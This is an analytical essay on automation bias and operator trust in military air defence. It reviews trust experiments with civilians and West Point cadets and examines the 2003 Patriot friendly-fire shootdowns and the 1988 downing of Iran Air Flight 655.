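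Once the software has missed a missile, the operator can no longer assume that an unmarked track is harmless, and has to watch the radar picture as well as the alerts. The alerts may still be as believable as before. For example, if software misses half of all missiles but never raises a false alarm, its crew should act on every alarm and keep checking the tracks it has not marked.

How much an operator should trust the absence of an alarm also depends on what is in the sky. With the error rates assumed in the Iraqi example, one unmarked track in about 455,000 would be a missile. In a raid of 100 missiles with 20 friendly aircraft present, the same software would miss one missile on average and leave about 20 aircraft unmarked, so about one unmarked track in 21 would be a missile. A raid therefore makes alarms more trustworthy and their absence less so, and an operator who simply trusts the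 software more during a raid will trust the absence of an alarm too much.

Operators may distrust an aid because it raises false alarms or because it misses threats. Designers can't avoid both kinds of distrust by changing the alarm threshold, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and a lower one does the opposite.

*Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) reports an experiment that tested whether people have a single level of trust in an aid, which false alarms and misses would both be expected to lower. Participants looked for an enemy target in a series of images, a task similar to a drone operator's, and received a recommendation from an aid before each image. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and which kind of error it made. Only one of the four theories they compared could account for what participants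 did. In that theory, several processes shape trust.

Researchers disagree about whether an aid's false alarms or its misses do more harm. Some evidence suggests that false alarms can be worse, but Rovira and Parasuraman found a marginal trend in the other direction, with air traffic controllers performing worse when the aid was prone to misses. The answer may depend on the job, since a controller can often dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the two aircraft, but a missed conflict becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unnoticed.

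### The older experiments on finding targets

Much of the early evidence comes from studies in which students looked at pictures. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and reported whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some worked alone, while others had an aid that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse (relying on the aid too much) was about twice as common as disuse (relying on it too little), at 27% and 13%, and this pattern held at every level of aid reliability.

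A result that does not change with reliability suggests poor calibration, because people should rely on a 60% reliable aid much less than on a 90% reliable one. In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) reports that reviews pooling many studies found that aids start to help at about 70% accuracy and that less accurate aids hinder people, which would include the 60% aid. Monfort warns against applying this threshold directly to identifying vehicles on a battlefield, because it averages over very different tasks.

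It fits air defence even less well. Almost all the objects detected over Iraq were friendly, so software that never raised an alarm would have been right about more than 99.9% of them while missing every missile.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied the relationship between trust and reliance for systems that help soldiers tell friend from foe. Older research found that people rely more on aids they trust and less when they are confident in their own ability, and both findings have held up in later, much larger samples. The finding that misuse is more common than disuse has not held up as clearly. One likely reason is that both of the large recent experiments showed people the aid's answer only after they had given their own. Laboratory studies have found disuse under these conditions, perhaps because people then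 have a decision to defend.

### Nine thousand adults in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

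Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After each answer, participants received advice and could change their minds, except in a control condition, where they received no advice and their first answer stood. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers randomised the kind of advice and whether it was right.

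The main result was that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice most often. The background score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. In the statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

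The top of that curve is the part least supported by data. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from zero to one, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The 16% figure therefore depends heavily on the shape of curve the researchers fitted.

A change of answer does not by itself show automation bias, because people who drop a wrong answer after good advice are counted together with people who drop a right answer after bad advice. A further analysis in the paper separates the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about half of the relevant changes when AI background was low and almost 70% when it was high. So people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to accept its advice, at least among those who were unsure of themselves.

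The experiment also supports the older finding about self-confidence. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to the description of the AI. They changed their answers about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was not. People who had scored badly responded similarly to both descriptions.

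When the adviser was well tested, participants followed a human most often, but when testing was incomplete, they were more likely to follow an AI. The perfect automation schema would roughly predict this, since it leads people to give an unproven machine more credit than an unproven person.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 Army officer cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 students from a compulsory international relations course, and those who took part earned a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

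The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did and had more mixed feelings about it. They were more likely to find it exciting and to see many useful applications, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets disagreed. The cadets could be both more enthusiastic and more suspicious if trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

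The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features themselves, and only when the advice came from the AI.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
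| Rejected correct advice, as a share of these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, in the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from over-reliance did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

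The table has two sets of figures for how often people followed wrong advice because each is based on different trials. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516 trials, but the advice was right in about half of those trials, so the error could not have occurred in them. The regression includes only the 870 trials, from both groups together, in which the advice was wrong, and this roughly doubles the rate. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and background in AI, which accounts for the small remaining difference. The regression figures are the better guide to what happens when an aid makes a mistake, though the cadets' 8.3% is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

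The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because they seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The paper describes its analysis as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each make 1,180 trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice. At that rate, about 519 of the easier trials would have come with advice, which is almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. A cadet who answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it may therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

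The number of recorded rejections also supports this reading. If about half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 recorded rejections would be nearly 90% of those trials. It is much more likely that most of these cadets were already right and had nothing to change.

If so, the groups could really differ despite their similar rates, because the cadets were right more often to begin with. The cadets would have kept a wrong answer against correct advice about half of the time, and the civilians about four-fifths of the time, if their first answers were as accurate as during practice. These estimates are rough because the main rounds were harder than practice, but they would mean that the cadets were less averse to the algorithm as well as less biased towards it.

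### What the cadet results can show about a trained crew

The AI in this experiment did not deserve trust, because its advice was right only about half of the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. This was true even of the AI that had supposedly been tested extensively. Participants who ignored all the advice would have lost nothing on average, so "rejecting correct advice" was a sensible policy here, though it would be a poor one with a good aid. Participants could not have found out that the advice was unreliable, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any advice was given.

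In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was not, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to justified confidence. The result shows that cadets took account of what they were told about testing, but not whether they would recalibrate their trust after watching an aid succeed or fail. That matters more for a crew that spends months with one system.

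The cadets' advantage may owe more to their skill at the task than to anything they had learned about AI. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance at recognising the aircraft, so many of them had little reason to defend their first answer. The difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment could have missed some of its effect.

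The samples were also taken at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Without civilians surveyed in 2025, the effect of military education can't be separated from the effect of the date. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft from a picture does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but the second is a response to something labelled AI, and chatbots became familiar to the public between the two surveys. The researchers attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to this familiarity.

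Even if the difference between the groups is entirely real, it may not apply to operators. The cadets had not spent months with one system, worked as part of a crew or sat through a quiet night before an alarm. They looked at still pictures with visible features, while a Patriot operator sees a track and a label. They also saw the AI's answer only after committing to their own, whereas a console normally displays the label from the start. This probably made them look less prone to over-reliance than they would be at a console.

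The study did not measure omission errors, in which people miss something because the aid did not alert them to it. Participants could not revise their answers when no advice came, so the results cannot show whether people relax when an aid is silent. Omission errors are half of the problem for an air defence crew, and the half that long watches make worse.

Keeping a first answer is also weak evidence of distrust, as the paper acknowledges. A participant may trust the AI but be surer of what they saw. The difference matters to a commander, who would need to show a distrustful operator evidence of how well the software works, but an overconfident one evidence of their own mistakes.

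The experiment gives good reason to doubt that civilian error rates apply to soldiers, but much less reason to expect an 8% error rate from a Patriot crew.

### Recent work with serving personnel

Experiments with trained air defence crews remain rare. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) found academic research on trust in military systems "less plentiful" than research on commercial ones. Kahn and colleagues (2026) tested students and described their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

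The closest recent research involves other kinds of operator. In a study described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues put thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator to test whether a pilot's opinion of one system spreads to others, which researchers had previously studied only in the laboratory. The question also matters for an air defence battery, where a faulty data link might lead a crew to doubt a working radar. But thirteen people are too few to establish how often operators make a particular mistake.

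In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran trials called DASH, in which battle management crews worked with and without AI tools. In one task, crews chose the best available weapon against an already identified target, which is close to the weapon assignment step in air defence. The trials compared the speed, quantity and quality of the crews' decisions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The headline of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates that the tools also produced hallucinations, or confident false outputs.

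In an account published by Nellis Air Force Base, one participant said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased his trust. He was using them as a starting point that he could improve. This approach suits planning, where a person can correct the remaining 20% before anyone acts on the plan, but an operator approving a shot has to accept or reject the whole recommendation.

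Measuring speed and decision quality can't show whether operators' trust in an aid is well placed. If the aid is usually right, a crew that copies all its advice will be fast and score well. Only planting errors in the advice would distinguish that crew from a careful one.

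## Over-reliance and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board notes that the batteries had no air defence role in that war; they were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had the right to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crews that shot down the aircraft believed they were firing at missiles because the software had labelled the tracks as missiles.

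### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (Official papers give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich time.) The second aircraft, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

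The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software seems to have worked as its engineers intended. They had based its criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, describes this descent as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

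The missing IFF reply was one of the criteria for the "missile" label, so it was not a second piece of evidence that the object was a missile. A crew member who saw the label and then noticed that the object had not replied might still have taken this as confirmation.

The Tornado probably did not reply to IFF signals because its IFF equipment had lost power, a failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Before take-off, the ground crew had tested only Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

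Information from outside the battery would have been the best check on the label. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so a crew who knew that no Iraqi aircraft were flying nearby would have had good reason to doubt it. But this battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy doubts that they could have identified the Tornado this way in time, but he argues that headquarters could have used the same link earlier to send narrower criteria for the crew to enter by hand.

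The crew could also have waited. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left once the battery had finished its checks. The RAF board's one-minute figure is better documented, because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early.

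### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Here the pilot also had to interpret a warning that a ground radar was tracking him, and decide whose radar it was. The Defense Science Board says that he was believed to be firing at an enemy missile system, and StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that he was looking for Iraqi air defences. He could have asked a controller. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other aircrews who had called airborne radar planes to make a Patriot battery break its lock while they manoeuvred to escape. A pilot who thinks a missile is about to launch may not want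 to wait for an answer, and the news reports do not say how long this pilot had.

Accounts conflict on what the battery was doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that it had locked on in preparation for firing. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. StrategyPage also reports that the crew had taken cover, adding that it was from Iraqi mortar fire, but suggests that the software recognised the F-16's IFF signal.

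If the crew did leave the battery on automatic, nobody was at the console to check a label or stop a shot. That would be the most extreme reliance of the three incidents, though the crew would have done it to avoid mortar shells, not because they trusted the software. The claim rests on press reports that disagree about what the software did, so it is weak evidence about over-reliance.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

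As a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado, commanders told some batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look at each target before a shot.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes a summary published by US Central Command, the matching reports made the crews and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

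The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting stopped them from firing. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired at the track. Two interceptors destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

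The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean that the director intended to fire. The investigators' wording, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is closer to Hawley's version. They wrote that the centre had ordered the battery "to launch status" and that the launch followed. They also found that someone had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how.

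The safeguard failed because making the launchers ready has a different effect in each mode. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must still approve the shot after making the launchers ready, but in automatic mode, taking them off standby is itself the approval. A director who wanted to save a few seconds by preparing early would naturally order the launchers made ready, and so remove the last barrier to firing. The second look that commanders wanted could happen only if everyone remembered this difference.

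It is also unclear what the radars had detected. In its summary, Central Command says the batteries detected the jet and mistook it for a missile, but does not explain how. Hawley says there was no object at the reported position. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and thinks the interceptor found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18 because it was nearby. If he is right, the jet's IFF may have been useless, since the software had never classified the jet. The second battery's report may also have added little evidence, because interference that created a false track on one radar could have created one on the other.

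The crews could have asked a source outside the Patriot network whether anyone had detected a launch. They could also have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board later concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort them and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and the timing supports his view. According to NBC News, White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet within ten seconds of White seeing them launch. Nobody seems to have carried out the recommendation, since Central Command said in December 2004 that the case warranted no disciplinary action.

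### Automatic, semi-automatic and "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" has caused some of the confusion about these incidents. In the RAF board's findings, it means that the battery that shot down the Tornado was working without a direct link to its battalion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which sounds as if the computer fired by itself. When Government Executive reported on an Army briefing after the war, it interpreted the advice to avoid "autonomous fire units" as advice to operate the systems manually, but the Army may have meant isolated batteries.

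The RAF board's published summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew as deciding and launching. Central Command's investigators also found that the crew fired, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also report that operators in semi-automatic mode confirmed some of the mistaken engagements of 2003. Hawley, however, attributes both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode. The accounts would be consistent if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, as the batteries were in the F/A-18 incident, because a person would then have had to approve firing at a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile. This is the most likely reading, but the published findings do not confirm it.

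Hawley's account of automatic mode in the F/A-18 shootdown is specific and fits the investigators' wording. Which mode the battery was in during the F-16 incident remains unsettled.

Even if a crew member approved the shot at the Tornado, that person had almost no outside information to add to the label and the lack of an IFF response. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its setting.

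### Brittle rules and brittle drills

Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", a term that covers two different failures here. The radar tracked the Tornado correctly, but the rule for recognising an anti-radiation missile was too broad. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley, the software applied a reasonable rule to a false track.

Different checks would catch these errors. An operator who knew which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had could have compared their speeds and flight paths with the Tornado's. The displayed data were accurate enough to show that the rule had misclassified the aircraft. McCarthy recommends training crews to classify targets from their flight characteristics and override the software. This training would not have helped with the false track, because its displayed data already matched a missile's.

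The Army's training prepared crews for neither problem. The RAF board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. An Army board criticised "rote drills", in which crews practised set procedures without having to judge whether the computer was right. Hawley points out that such training makes the crew brittle too. Crews trained this way have never practised the situations that the rules handle badly, so they are least useful as a check when the software is most likely to be wrong.

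### What the inquiries blamed

The official explanations for the Tornado shootdown differ in emphasis. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, IFF procedures, and the battery's isolation. The other three were the transponder, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

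The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but a transponder fault in one aircraft does not adequately explain why the system treated a missing reply as evidence of an attack. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises. According to the Army briefing described by Government Executive, one reason was that transponders in earlier tests had received so many queries that they jammed. The Army therefore had good reason to expect that friendly aircraft would sometimes fail to reply.

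The Defense Science Board also blamed Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the lack of a shared air picture. It found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar planes could not reliably exchange tracks or tell which tracks referred to the same object. This finding fits the Tornado shootdown well but the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because the two batteries and the command centre in the F/A-18 case did share information, and sharing it made them more certain of a mistake. A better network would have helped them only if it had brought in evidence from a different kind of source.

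McCarthy examines why nobody corrected the errors before the Tornado reached the battery. He uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation. The analyst sets out who should have prevented each hazard, what those people believed and what information reached them. The Patriot crew believed a missile was attacking them, and the Tornado crew believed their IFF was working. The RAF unit that prepared the aircraft believed a ground test was enough. Higher up, the air headquarters had published a route for returning aircraft that did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions, even though liaison officers linked the air headquarters to the land headquarters that controlled the batteries.

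This makes it easier to see how sensible people together produced the accident, and to identify earlier chances to prevent it. The Ministry of Defence found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during its mission, and McCarthy asks why no air traffic controller had noticed. His account relies on the published British and American summaries, so he reorganises the known facts and sometimes has to guess what staff at a headquarters were thinking. He does not cover the F/A-18.

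The Army Research Laboratory's explanation of the shootdowns focused on trust. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's team to explain how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss in Texas and watched crews train. Hawley describes a chain of causes that started long before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to deal with the rest, without testing whether people could do that job. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the warning did not reach the training courses. Crews learned instead to trust "the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

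Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) makes clear that the phrase often quoted from this work, "unwarranted trust in automation", was Vane's description of what worried him when he commissioned the study. The team therefore started with over-trust as a likely answer rather than reaching it by ruling out others. Hawley also had a stake in the result, because he had warned against Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he wrote that warning eleven years before the accidents, so hindsight can't explain it. The RAF board, which had no such history, independently found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

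Misplaced trust in the label fits both shootdowns better than the other explanations do. The others are still needed, because an equally trusting crew would not have fired at the Tornado if its transponder had responded.

### Whose misuse?

Hawley calls the crews' reliance on the system misuse. The term fits the crew that shot down the Tornado, who acted on a label that was much less reliable than they believed. But it can also suggest that they ignored something they should have known, and there is little evidence of that. The Army had told them to trust the software, had not told them about its known errors and had sent the battery to work without its communications equipment. Given what they knew, trusting the label was reasonable.

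The tactical director in the F/A-18 incident fits the term less well. The director relied on the missile reports but, if Hawley is right, did not mean to let the computer decide whether to fire. The fatal mistake was misunderstanding what the order would do, and someone who distrusted the software could have made it too. The people who had kept the batteries in automatic mode, with only the standby setting to prevent a shot, relied on automation in a riskier way than the director did.

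Misuse therefore describes the organisation better than it describes either crew. Hawley reaches a similar view and says his team was careful not to place too much blame on the crews, who had done what they were trained to do. This judgment could change if many other crews with the same training had received similar false labels and held their fire, because the two that fired would then look unusually trusting. The published inquiries do not record how often that happened.

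### Two fratricides in eleven engagements

Hawley's 2007 review calls the fratricide rate of 18% (two of eleven engagements) unacceptable. This figure is a poor measure of how likely Patriot was to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

The rate depends heavily on what the enemy did. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Iraq also launched six missiles that the batteries let pass because of where they would land. If crews had fired at those too, the rate would have been two in seventeen, about 12%, with the same two aircraft lost. For a pilot, the more relevant figure is two losses in about 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500, although many of those sorties probably never came near a Patriot battery.

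If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, two fratricides in eleven engagements would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 52%. Per sortie, the range is about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. Both ranges assume that the two incidents came from the same process, which is doubtful because different software rules produced the two labels and commanders had changed the launch procedure between the incidents.

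The inquiries are more informative than the rate. Investigating a single accident can prove that a rule was too broad or that an order had a hidden meaning, but it can't show how often either problem will kill someone.

### What the Army changed

In response, the Air Force first withdrew the batteries' authority to engage on their own. By December 2004 the U.S. Army had also announced changes to hardware, software and tactics, including satellite radio at battalion level to improve contact with higher headquarters.

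The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which, according to Armed Forces Journal, requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This fixes the flaw that the F/A-18 incident exposed, because a crew can prepare to fire without authorising a shot. It does not help an operator decide whether the track is real.

The Army also planned a fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled loosely on an Aegis cruiser's combat information center, which would take over firing decisions if it proved successful. Hawley quotes the reasoning that it was no longer viable to leave engagements to "two people inside a van". The centre would have more people and more information, but it would still have only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile.

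The Army tested this arrangement in about 2006, together with new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had not met their training goals beforehand, so the test did not establish how well a properly prepared crew would have done with the new equipment, but it did show that operators still needed expertise despite the better software. Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, and the Pentagon's chief tester said much the same about a later test, according to Armed Forces Journal. Hawley's team later demonstrated a different kind of training, but the Army did not adopt it widely.

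In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. It had added oversight to the chain of decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. But the courses were not substantially longer, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum. Operators still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

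Hawley's judgment is more than nine years old and comes from one well-placed observer, so it is not enough to establish how good today's crews are. A short combat record without fratricides would not be enough either. If the true fratricide rate had stayed at 18% per engagement, crews would still complete eleven engagements without one about 11% of the time.

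## Under-reliance and the cost of holding a system back

In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people relied on a wrong label. People can also do harm by not relying on a system that is right. An operator may override a correct output, for instance by vetoing a shot at a real missile because the track looks like an aircraft. After many false alarms, an operator may ignore a real alarm. A commander may order launchers onto standby, so that a battery can track a missile but not fire at it. A crew may also supervise so closely that the system fires too late because it has to wait for them.

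Overriding an output or ignoring an alert usually affects one track, but standby orders and close supervision affect every track until someone changes them. The person who chose them may be at a headquarters far from the battery.

Failing to use automation that would have helped is disuse, but distrust is only one possible cause. A crew may keep its launchers on standby because of an order, or miss an alert because it is busy with another target. Evidence that the software works well might reassure a distrustful crew, but it would not help one that is short of time or following orders.

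### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and the buttons that operators pressed.

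The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The flight left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the Navy had sent to its ships.

The ship's radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about seven minutes later. He had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, and for much of that time he was dealing with the boats and a gun that had stopped working. The ship had broadcast repeated warnings and received no answer.

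| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A rapid descent in the final part of the approach |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, with one brief Mode II reading on a separate device | Mode II, code 1100, which they linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | A turn away from the route into an attack position |
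| Aircraft type | None | F-14 |

The Mode II reading probably came from another aircraft. The operator who queried the track had set the device to accept replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it moved. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the device may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The device registered the code only in the first minutes of the flight, but by then the operator had announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody else in the combat information center disputed the F-14 label.

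The altitude error is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began saying that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his review of the investigation that the coordinator's own console would have shown a steady climb.

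Several people could have caught the mistake. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the altitude on a console in front of him, but he passed on the reports without checking them. He later testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers relied on this officer and had set his own large display to show the small boats. The crew's trust in each other therefore contributed to the mistake much as a wrong label did in the Patriot cases.

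Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who strongly expect an event may reject information that does not fit it and misperceive the rest. The crew had been expecting an Iranian attack, they were under fire, and someone had already announced an F-14. The explanation is plausible, but the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and almost any mistake can be blamed on expectation once its outcome is known.

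The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the altitude reports changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably did not. He reasoned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept treating the track as "unidentified assumed hostile". Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

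Rogers's earlier behaviour gives Crist's view some support. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited when the aircraft reached that point because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Since he had already held fire because one sign of an attack was missing, he might have done so again if he had known the aircraft was climbing.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

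In their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

The investigation does not support this. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude correctly, but Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft. People still had to judge that. He added that the sensors had given the crew no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. The Mode III reply did not rule out an F-14 either, because a military aircraft could send one to disguise itself.

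The claim seems to come from the 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis, in which Kahn and colleagues wrote that Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. They cite a 2018 magazine article for this rather than the investigation. Their earlier wording was also more cautious about the crew, who "did not seem to recognize the information". Changing this from failing to notice the information to rejecting it makes the crew sound more hostile to the computer than the evidence suggests.

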